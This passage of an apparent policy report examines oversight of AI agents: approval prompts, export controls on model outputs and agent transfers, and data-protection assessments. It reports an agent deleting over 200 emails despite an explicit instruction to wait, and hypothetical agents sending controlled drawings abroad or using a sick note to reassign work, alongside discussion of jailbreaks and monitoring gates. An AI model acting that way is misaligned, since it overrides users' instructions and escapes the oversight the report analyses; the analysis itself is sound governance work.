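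That comparison is weak evidence for the controller's advantage, because the simpler system could not have caught any of the changes. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that checking the rules again at the moment of payment would detect many of them. Such a check would certainly detect that $7,200 exceeds $5,000. Their controller would also show which approval the payment relied on and why that approval no longer counted, which matters more to an auditor than to the claimant. Two of the four authors give addresses at RunCtrl, a vendor in this field. Nobody has yet reported how the design performs in a working business.

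The extra checking also made more work for people. The simpler system sent 5 of the 43 proposed actions to a human reviewer, and the controller sent 14. An insurer that adopted the controller would avoid some stale approvals but have a longer review queue, which would affect reviewers' attention as already described.

Permission prompts can also produce stale approvals. A Codex user who approves a type of action for the whole session has agreed to later actions without seeing them. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer for Claude Code could also treat earlier consent as covering more than the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer sometimes accepted the request as permission for a command that overwrites the project's shared history.

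### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox without waiting for her approval.

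Yue messaged the agent from her phone to try to stop it, which had no effect, and then ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent that she had to kill all the processes on the machine. The agent replied that it had violated her instruction. The published accounts all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, though she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

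The instruction was clear, and the agent had followed it for weeks on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the record of a long session to fit in the model's working memory. Compaction can remove an instruction given at the start, though nobody has confirmed that this happened here.

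Whatever the cause, the requirement to ask first existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow. Nothing outside the model held the delete command for Yue's approval. A Claude Code prompt is different because the surrounding software won't run the command until the user responds. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Anyone assessing an approval rule for an agent has to find out whether software enforces the rule or the model is only told to follow it. They also need to know how to stop the agent, since Yue could message it by phone but couldn't shut it down that way.

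### Reserving approval for a few actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from overusing approval. People might judge well if they saw only a few well-described requests, each for a consequential action.

Some evidence suggests that people review certain requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, so the higher figure shows that they read plans but not that they catch hazards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps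 because they are used to having something concrete to check. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions on high-stakes production systems, even though an automated check is now the default for many of its users.

An agent can depart from a plan after a person approves it, a drawback that the rejection rate does not show. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by limiting what it could do and planning with it. Mitchell and colleagues, citing those interviews, warn that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But the approved plan is another list of actions made in advance, and the agent still chooses each tool call as it goes.

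Someone also has to decide which actions a person should review, and users don't seem to do this well. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant later asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task.

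This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still approved more, so a modest cut in the number of prompts is evidently not enough. The comparison has weaknesses, because Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment, and a person may have wanted the lounge pass. But the prompts described each action in plain language and the session lasted about 11 minutes, so neither technical jargon nor fatigue from a long day explains the approvals.

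If users won't sort the actions, the organisation has to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and assigning each class of consequential action, such as money transfers and deletions, to an explicit form of oversight. Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review the rest. They also propose planting known-bad requests in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, and letting reviewers stop an agent as well as refuse its requests.

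A classification like this is also a list made in advance, but it is shorter because it names kinds of consequence instead of individual actions. It is hard to apply to an action that nobody foresaw. A tool named "delete file" is easy to classify, but a script that the agent has just written may contain a line that deletes files. Yan had a language model sort tools by consequence from their descriptions, and simulated rules that banned each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

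Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a policy can call for human approval, but must specify when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the answer permits afterwards. Software outside the agent has to apply that policy to every proposed action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. The guarantee then covers only the actions that the software refers to a person. If the software misclassifies a dangerous action as routine, nobody sees the request.

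## Export controls on technical information

A person approving an agent's request to send a file usually considers whether the task requires sending it. If the file describes a military part, then under US export law the company must also determine, before the file is sent, which regulation covers the information and who will be able to see it.

### Lists, licences and deemed exports

Two US agencies run the main export control systems. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's Commerce Control List describes these items by their technical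 characteristics and gives each entry a number, such as 4A004 for certain types of computer. A company that cannot tell which system applies can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

ITAR and the EAR both cover information as well as objects. Under ITAR, "technical data" includes the information required to design, make, operate, repair or test a military item. The EAR uses the term "technology" for the information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. A drawing, a table of test results or an explanation on a video call can qualify.

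An export licence covers a particular item, destination, end user and end use. Suppose a company has a licence to send the drawing of an aircraft part to a machine shop in Norway, which will make spares. The licence doesn't let the company send the drawing to a different shop, or let the Norwegian shop use it to design a new part. ITAR is stricter than the EAR. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, ITAR requires government authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person, whereas the EAR has several exceptions, including some for allied countries.

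Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, as HGM Legal's *Global AI shut down* explains. A Texas company that shows a controlled drawing to a Norwegian engineer in its office has therefore exported it to Norway. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that giving a foreign national access to a code repository or a design discussion on Zoom can also count as an export. The rule applies even to people with valid work visas, but not to permanent residents, who count as US persons.

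Civil liability is strict, so the government can penalise a company for an unlicensed export without proving that anyone intended it or was careless.

When companies follow these rules, the government can rely on controlled information moving only in transfers that someone classified first. Classifying information here means working out which list entry, if any, covers it, not marking it secret. An agent can break this guarantee by sending an existing document somewhere nobody considered. It can also write new controlled information, which nobody could have classified beforehand.

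### Controlled information in model outputs

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes a test of whether public AI models would produce information that ITAR controls. The Law Reform Institute, a policy research organisation, ran the test with an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under ITAR. They questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of the Munitions List, using plain queries and no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Every model produced information that would likely qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category.

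The institute calls this a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models produce such information, and nobody built the items to check whether the answers were accurate. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how sensitive the answers were. The word "likely" reflects one expert's judgement, since DDTC did not rule on any of the answers. However, someone using jailbreaks would probably obtain more, and models have improved since the tests.

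The institute gives three reasons why the exemptions for public information in both systems don't always cover a model's output, even though models learn mostly from public text. First, a model can combine scattered facts, or extrapolate from them, to produce something that no source contains. Second, the ITAR exemption covers only certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research, while the EAR exemption extends to open websites, so a fact from a public web page may be exempt under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR. Third, a model's answer to one user is not a publication.

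How much the first reason matters depends on how far an answer goes beyond its sources. A model that repeats a textbook has probably released nothing controlled, while one that calculates a missing dimension of a missile part may have. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to compare the answer with everything already published on the subject.

### The exporter and the time needed to classify

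Export control liability falls on the exporter. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" out of the country, while ITAR does not explicitly define the term. If an engineer emails drawings to an overseas factory, the exporter is the engineer or their employer.

The exporter is harder to identify when a user in China asks an American model for controlled data. The user is the recipient, so cannot be the exporter. The institute considers the company that developed and deployed the model the most defensible choice, since that company decides who can use the model and which safeguards it has. Under strict liability, the company could still face a penalty even if a user had tricked the model.

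The institute limits this conclusion to closed models whose developer also deploys them. With agents, the provider and the deployer are often different companies. A manufacturer may connect a provider's model to its own documents and tools, and the agent may then send out a report that combines a company drawing with engineering knowledge from the model's training. If the exporter is whoever controls the sending, the manufacturer looks like the exporter, since it chose the tools and supplied the drawing. But only the provider could have trained the model not to supply the engineering knowledge. Under strict liability, neither company can avoid liability just because it did not choose the transfer, but the rule doesn't determine which of them is liable.

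Whoever counts as the exporter has little time to classify the information. Just Security describes classification as hours of expert work comparing technical details with regulatory criteria. The rules that apply also depend on the recipient. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African sees it in the United States, and be entirely prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can disguise their location and identity, so a model cannot reliably determine which rules apply.

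AI developers therefore have three poor options. They can attempt a classification they cannot do reliably, block so many technical subjects that the model loses much of its value, or release the model and risk breaking the law. The institute argues that blocking would also help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no comparable restrictions.

The institute wants the government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use items, and to consider what foreign models can already produce. It considers a standard of zero failures unachievable. The proposal is realistic, but it would weaken the guarantee, because the government would accept that some controlled information will move without anyone having classified it.

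A better remedy for AI companies' own staff is a technology control plan, which universities and defence contractors already use. It combines staff screening and training with access restrictions, logs of model use and regular audits. A company can do this because it knows its employees' nationalities, but it usually doesn't know those of public chatbot users.

### An aerospace firm's agent and a controlled drawing

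An agent with tools can also export a document that people classified correctly years ago. The following example is hypothetical, and its legal conclusions are this report's reading of the rules above, not an agency's ruling.

A US aerospace firm makes parts for military aircraft. An engineer who is a US citizen asks the firm's agent whether a wing bracket would survive a heavier load. The drawing of the bracket is technical data under ITAR and is labelled as such, and the firm has no licence to export it. The agent has three approved tools that could do the analysis. One is a program on the firm's own servers in Ohio. Another is a cloud simulation service with servers in Virginia and some foreign support staff. The third passes the task to a US contractor's agent. The firm's agent tries the internal program first but may switch to one of the other tools if it gets an error.

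| Choice | Is the call an export? | What a runtime gate could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal program | No, if only US persons can see the drawing and the results | The server's location and who can open the results folder | Whether a colleague later shows the results to a foreign national |
| Cloud service | Yes, if foreign staff open the drawing, and possibly if they merely have access to it | The server's location, the service's name and the drawing's label | Which of the service's employees can open the file, and their nationalities |
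| Contractor's agent | Not if only US persons receive the drawing, but a later step by the contractor's agent may be | The contractor's name and address, and the drawing's label | Which tools the contractor's agent will choose, and where they send the drawing |

The cloud service is the easiest of the three to misjudge. Its servers are in Virginia, so a gate that checked only their location would treat the upload as domestic. But opening the file would be an ordinary export if a support engineer did it in India, and a deemed export if a foreign colleague did it in Virginia. To prevent both, the firm would have to ask the service about its staff in advance and record the answer where the gate could use it.

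The first transfer, to the contractor, may be lawful. The firm could require the contractor by contract to share the drawing only with US persons, and its gate could check that the contract exists. But at the moment of transfer, neither company can tell where the contractor's agent will send the drawing next.

A gate that relies on labels can miss controlled information in text the agent writes itself. Instead of uploading the drawing, the agent might write a short description for the cloud service, giving the bracket's alloy, thickness and load limit. The description could be technical data too, but it would have no label. A cautious gate could treat everything the agent writes after opening the drawing as controlled, but it would also block harmless messages, such as a request to book a meeting room. A gate that tried to judge each message by its content would face the same classification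 problem as the AI developers.

The agent may have exported the drawing before choosing a tool, because it has to send the contents to its language model to read them. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the firm needs to know where those servers are and whether the provider's foreign staff can see what customers send. A gate that inspected only tool calls would miss this transfer.

The firm could avoid most of these problems by running the model on its own servers and letting the gate send labelled drawings only to the internal program. This would restore the guarantee for labelled documents, but the agent would have no alternative when the program failed.

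### Unlisted items and the knowledge test

No list can include every item that might help someone build a weapon. In the early 1990s, the US government added catch-all controls for widely available items that are useful in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item will contribute to one of these uses.

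An exporter counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware of a "high probability" of one or deliberately avoids learning the facts. Exporters must also look for red flags, meaning unusual circumstances that suggest a prohibited use, and resolve any suspicions before sending anything.

Catch-all controls assume that a person looks at the transaction, although they seem well suited to agents because nobody has to list the items in advance. Suppose a US pump manufacturer lets an agent answer customers' technical questions. A foreign customer asks how to maintain seals that are exposed to a corrosive gas, and the advice is not on any list. In an earlier message, the customer mentioned that the gas is uranium hexafluoride, which is used to enrich uranium. A salesperson would probably recognise the red flag and stop, but the agent reads both messages and sends the advice, and no employee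 sees either message.

The government could argue that the company knew, because the warning was in its own records and a company that arranges for nobody to read its customers' emails may be deliberately avoiding the facts. The company could reply that it automated its correspondence to save time, not to avoid the facts, and that it isn't aware of a text just because a language model processed it. The definition CSET describes doesn't settle whether an agent's owner counts as knowing a fact that the agent has access to.

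This uncertainty matters less for listed information, because strict civil liability doesn't depend on what anyone knew. The catch-all rule for unlisted information does require knowledge, so an agent could help a weapons programme without the company breaking the rule.

A company could restore much of the protection by having software search for red flags and hold suspicious messages for a trained employee. Once the employee has read a message, the company clearly has knowledge. This gives companies an incentive not to screen carefully, because careful screening will reveal more transactions that they have to refuse. The duty to look for red flags counters that incentive, but BIS would have to make clear that the duty applies to correspondence that only an agent reads.

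The EAR also restrict what US persons do to support such weapons programmes, even if the information involved is public or entirely foreign. "Support" includes making a shipment easier or performing a service that helps the prohibited use. CSET points out that US persons include companies as well as citizens and permanent residents. An AI agent is none of these, so its help counts only if the law treats that help as the company's conduct.

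BIS can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, after which the company can't claim ignorance. These notices are usually called "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used them to stop US companies supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. In June 2026, Commerce used one to restrict access to AI models.

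### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

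Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. This supports the Law Reform Institute's argument that AI companies can't reliably identify who receives their models' outputs, although a company with several months to prepare could verify more users' identities.

The department then reopened access in stages. On 26 June, it lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a set of "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that an annex to the letter named these organisations and that their foreign employees could use the model too. The annex was in effect an allowlist of recipients. On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

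The order controlled access to the whole model, which avoided the need to classify each answer. A foreign user needed a licence whether asking about a missile part or a recipe. This is simpler to enforce than a rule about outputs, but it amounts to the blanket restriction that the institute considers unworkable.

Its legal basis is also doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Those opinions concern access to software, so they don't necessarily exempt controlled information in a model's answer. Mayer Brown also points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

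In a letter, four members of Congress asked the department to explain its criteria and to say whether other models had the same capabilities and whether it planned a general rule (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Companies therefore have little to guide them beyond one withdrawn order, which applied to a single developer. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), dated 31 May, dealt with licences for advanced chips. As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published general guidance on model outputs or on transfers that an agent chooses. An aerospace firm would have to assess its agent's transfers under rules written for people who send files.

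### Remote access to advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gone further in regulating remote access to computing power. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts advanced chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies. The US already required a licence to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same computing power from a data centre in another country.

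The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with significant computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines the chips' speed with the precision of their calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

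A traditional licensing decision happens before shipment. Under the new rule, a data centre that acquired its chips lawfully needs a licence once it begins to supply a covered company above the threshold, even if it was not party to the original export. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Data centres therefore have to keep track of their customers, and of who owns those customers, for as long as they use the chips.

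This approach copes with agents better than a list of items does, at least for computing power. The data centre has to know who the customer is and how much computing power the customer uses, and it can meter that use automatically. It doesn't have to predict what the customer's software will do, and an agent might change its plan many times without affecting the customer's identity or usage.

Identifying the customer is harder because the rule also covers indirect access. If a Chinese company rents through a reseller in another country, the data centre may see only the reseller's account. An AI agent that rents computing power for its owner could add another intermediary.

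The rule also has an exception that depends on what the customer does. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents chips abroad for its recommender system and gives an agent control of them. If the agent uses spare capacity to train a general-purpose model, the customer and the amount of computing power stay the same, but the exception may no longer apply. To find out, the data centre would have to monitor what the chips are being used for.

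The rule's main changes do not concern the information that a model or agent sends to a user. The rule also removed the Commerce Control List entry for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and the government never enforced it. BIS now has a detailed rule on who can rent the chips that run an agent, but no comparable rule on what information the agent can send.

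## Data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments

Export control law depends on what a piece of information is and who receives it, while data protection law also depends on why an organisation uses it. In the European Union, an organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must describe that use and assess its effects on people before starting. The EU's AI Act adds a similar duty for some users of AI systems.

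### What an organisation must describe beforehand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK has its own version. Under the GDPR, almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including reading it, counts as "processing". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For an office agent, the controller is normally the deployer.

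Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains that Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for any proposed operation likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The controller describes the planned operations and their purposes, explains why they are necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. If the risk would still be high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting.

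Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most are public bodies or private providers of public services, but the duty also covers companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. Deployers must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific harms those people might suffer. They must also set out who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. According to *EU Digital Laws*, they must complete the assessment before first deployment and notify the market surveillance authority of the outcome. The duty does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

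The two assessments overlap. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has said organisations may be able to cover both in one document, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports.

Together, the rules are meant to guarantee that someone considers the effects of high-risk processing before it begins. They don't guarantee that the processing is harmless or that the assessor predicted its effects correctly. When an employer introduces an agent, employees can at least rely on someone having considered how it might affect them and recorded the answer.

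### Purpose limitation

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and can't later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A gym that collects addresses to post membership cards can't sell the addresses to an insurer. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect the person.

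Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published detailed guidance titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* in February 2026. It states that if an agent's work involves using a person's data for a new purpose, the controller must inform that person beforehand. A controller can't do that if it learns of the new purpose only after the agent has acted.

Stating a purpose broad enough to cover whatever the agent might do would avoid this problem. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns against this in its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents. A purpose such as "helping staff with office work" would rarely be breached, but employees would learn almost nothing from it about what might happen to their data.

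### A scheduling assistant and a sick note

In a hypothetical example, a city council gives its managers an agent that arranges meetings. The agent can read a manager's mailbox and calendar, update the team's project plan and send messages. The council carries out a DPIA because the technology is new and employees can't easily refuse to have their data processed.

A manager asks the agent to arrange a project review before the end of the month. The agent uses only approved tools. In the mailbox, it finds a sick note from Marta, a planner who will be away for six weeks after surgery. Two of her projects are due for review, so the agent assigns them to a colleague in the project plan and emails him the reason.

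The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the board adopted in March for public consultation, shows where the council's assessment no longer matches what happens.

| Line of the template | What the council wrote | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, with a box for health data | Names, availability and messages; health data: "No" | Read a sick note |
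| Purposes | Arranging meetings | Reassigned work |
| Secondary or compatible uses | None | Used health information to decide who does which job |
| Type of operations | Collection, use, sharing | Collected, used and shared data, as described |
| Legal ground for using health data | Blank | Used health data with no recorded ground |

The agent's choice made only the purposes line wrong. The health data line was already wrong, since a manager's mailbox is likely to contain sick notes. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether an agent could infer or use sensitive data even when its purpose doesn't require any. A more careful assessor would therefore have ticked "Yes" for health data and recorded a legal ground, but might still not have foreseen that a meeting scheduler would reassign someone's work.

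The operations line is still accurate only because "use" and "sharing" cover almost anything. If the council had given its purpose as "office administration", the purpose line would arguably still be accurate too, and the assessment would have covered an incident that nobody had considered.

Reassigning the projects could have been lawful if the manager had done it. Employers can use health data where employment law requires it, and someone has to do an absent employee's work. But the manager would probably have told the colleague only that Marta was away, and might have asked her how to divide the projects.

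The council would not have needed a fundamental rights assessment for a meeting scheduler, which is not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and the agent did something close to that. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) criticises the Act for relying on a fixed "intended purpose" when an agent chooses its steps as it works. The paper goes too far in calling all of an agent's intermediate actions unforeseeable, since an assessor could easily have foreseen that this agent would open the sick note.

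### Limiting what the agent can read

Osmond and Jego also argue that an agent's purpose can't become too wide by itself, because its instructions and tools determine what it can reach. If it reads more personal data than it needs, they blame the developer for not restricting its access. The council could have prevented this incident by letting the agent see only calendars. But the agent would then have missed the many meeting requests that arrive by email, and it could still have seen health information in a calendar entry such as "hospital, 9am". Once an agent has a legitimate reason to read a mailbox, access controls don't determine how it uses what it finds there.

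The AEPD recommends labelling emails and documents by content, removing personal data the task doesn't need, and keeping a separate memory for each kind of processing. A sick note the agent read for one task would then not resurface in another. Simply telling the agent to respect privacy is less reliable. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions.

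The AEPD also describes a "Rule of 2", which is based on an agent's capabilities, so nobody has to predict its actions. An agent should not process untrusted input, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once, and it needs safeguards even if it does only two of these. The council's agent does all three, and its input is untrusted because anyone can email the manager. The council could comply by requiring approval for each action, or by letting the agent read only verified internal messages. With the second option, Marta's genuine sick note could still lead the agent to reassign her projects. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity.

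### Activities that nobody can enumerate

The problem extends beyond data protection. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk management requires an organisation to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it before deployment. With a broad agent, the assessor has to approve activities that are "by construction, not enumerable". Many such systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise. Reid and colleagues consulted selected companies rather than conducting a survey, so it is unclear how common this is.

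The usual way to get approval is to restrict the agent until it fits a traditional assessment. A restricted agent can still be valuable for a repetitive task, but this approach rules out the general-purpose "digital worker" that many companies want. Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives, both as open questions.

The first is to have the agent submit its plans for approval. The council's agent might propose to read the mailbox for people's availability, suggest three times and send invitations. A manager would reasonably approve that, but the agent would find the sick note while carrying out the first step. The approval would protect Marta only if the agent had to stop and submit a new plan before changing anyone's work. The manager would also be a poor substitute for the original assessors. The EDPB template includes the advice of the data protection officer, who monitors the organisation's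 compliance, and the views of the people affected. An organisation can't gather those for every plan.

A stricter version turns the plan into a program. Reid and colleagues include this among their controls for data leaks: a planning agent writes a script to process the data but does not handle the data. Separate software runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations. If the council's agent worked this way, a sick note could not prompt it to reassign work, because the agent would never read the note. But it also could not respond usefully to unexpected emails, and doing so is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

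The second alternative is to give the agent more responsibility as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The AEPD similarly suggests starting with low-risk processing and a limited set of cases. It also recommends "golden tests", in which an organisation repeats a fixed set of tasks with known correct results whenever the system changes. The council could fill an invented mailbox with sick notes and check whether the agent acts on them. A trial on real mailboxes would already count as processing, so the council would have to complete any required DPIA first.

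A clean trial doesn't rule out regular misuse. If the agent completes 300 test runs without misusing any data, the council can be 95% confident that the true rate of misuse is below about 1%. At 200 requests a day, that would still allow up to two incidents daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the provider doesn't change the model, which it may do within a month.

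### The comparison with employees

Employers never listed everything an employee might do with a mailbox either. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replaces an administrator who books travel. If the agent uses the same services, the organisation is still carrying out the same data processing. One could conclude that assessing an agent should be no harder than assessing the job it takes over.

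This is partly right. A DPIA describes operations and purposes, and has never had to predict everything a clerk might do. If a clerk told colleagues about Marta's surgery, the council would treat it as misconduct, not as a gap in its assessment. The council could leave such actions unlisted because it trained its clerks in confidentiality and could make them explain their actions, discipline them or dismiss them.

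Only some of this works for an agent. The provider trains the model and the deployer gives it instructions, but the meeting tests show that training and instructions may not be enough. The agent can produce an explanation, though this is weak evidence of why it acted. Nobody can sanction an agent in any meaningful sense, so Reid and colleagues conclude that evidence from an apprenticeship would not create the same accountability for an agent as for a person. The council can switch the agent off or restrict it, but only to prevent further harm.

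However, sanctions probably explain only part of why employees behave well. Most clerks keep a sick note private because they understand that it is private, and threats do little to prevent honest mistakes. An agent also has the advantage that the council can test it on thousands of invented mailboxes and log every message it opens, which would be impractical or oppressive with a clerk. Scale is a more serious difference. Reid and colleagues point out that many copies of an agent can share the same flaw, so a misunderstanding that would affect one office with a human clerk could affect every department on the same day.

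### How far the deployer's liability fills the gap

The law can still sanction the organisation that deploys the agent. The ICO states that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal data, even if they try to blame the agent. The AEPD adds that a controller can't shift its duties onto the agent's user or supervisor. A company that breaches purpose limitation can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people harmed by the breach can claim compensation.

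Liability therefore gives the deployer a reason to design the agent carefully. The ICO observes that organisations don't fully control an agent's behaviour but do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The incentive is weaker for the council, because each EU country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. The incentive also depends on someone discovering the misuse, and Marta might see only that her projects had moved.

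Even if the penalty were certain and heavy, an assessor still wouldn't know what the agent will do. The penalty might make the assessor more likely to refuse approval, which is what Reid and colleagues describe. Liability can replace some of the deterrent effect that sanctions have on employees, but it can't ensure that anyone considered the effects on Marta before the agent acted.

### What regulators have said about agents

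By December 2026, several regulators had discussed agents, but few had explained how to assess them. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that the ICO's report is not formal guidance. In the report, the ICO says organisations must carry out a DPIA if deploying an agent will create a high risk. It also warns that staff who experiment with agents may soon be processing personal data in ways nobody anticipated. Some agents exist only for a single task, so they may be gone before the data protection officer knows about them.

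The AEPD's guidance is much more detailed. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė describes it as the first guidance this elaborate on the subject from a European data protection authority. In October the AEPD followed it by advising users to set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent authorisations and review the agents' memory and history (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026).

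The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a description of agentic AI that, according to Osmond and Jego, limits the term to systems that coordinate several agents. An organisation that followed this definition might overlook a single AI office assistant, even though one agent with access to a mailbox can cause the problems described above.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe. In a statement on 4 December, the DPC (2026) warned that connecting an agent to someone's email also exposes the data of people who write to them, who probably don't know about the agent. Several companies promised the DPC that they would not train AI models on private communications. Those promises cover only training, so they would not stop an agent from using a sick note it finds in an email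 to reassign work.

In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and planned to adopt them in November.

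Regulators' clearest guidance on reassessment covers organisations that introduce an agent into existing work. The AEPD says this changes the nature of the processing, so the controller must carry out a new risk management cycle and review any existing DPIA. The AEPD doesn't require a DPIA for every agent, because the need depends on the processing and the type of system. The EDPB template lists "Data processing has changed" among the reasons for an assessment, and the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes.

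These rules work when a person makes the change, such as when the council buys the agent or connects it to a new database. In the mailbox example, the agent changed the purpose during a run, and the change may have lasted only a few seconds. A review can't begin until someone notices the change. The AEPD therefore wants organisations to automate their supervision at least as much as the processing, and the ICO suggests that they may need a separate system to monitor an agent's logs and intervene. Without such supervision, the council might learn that its assessment was out of date only if Marta complained.

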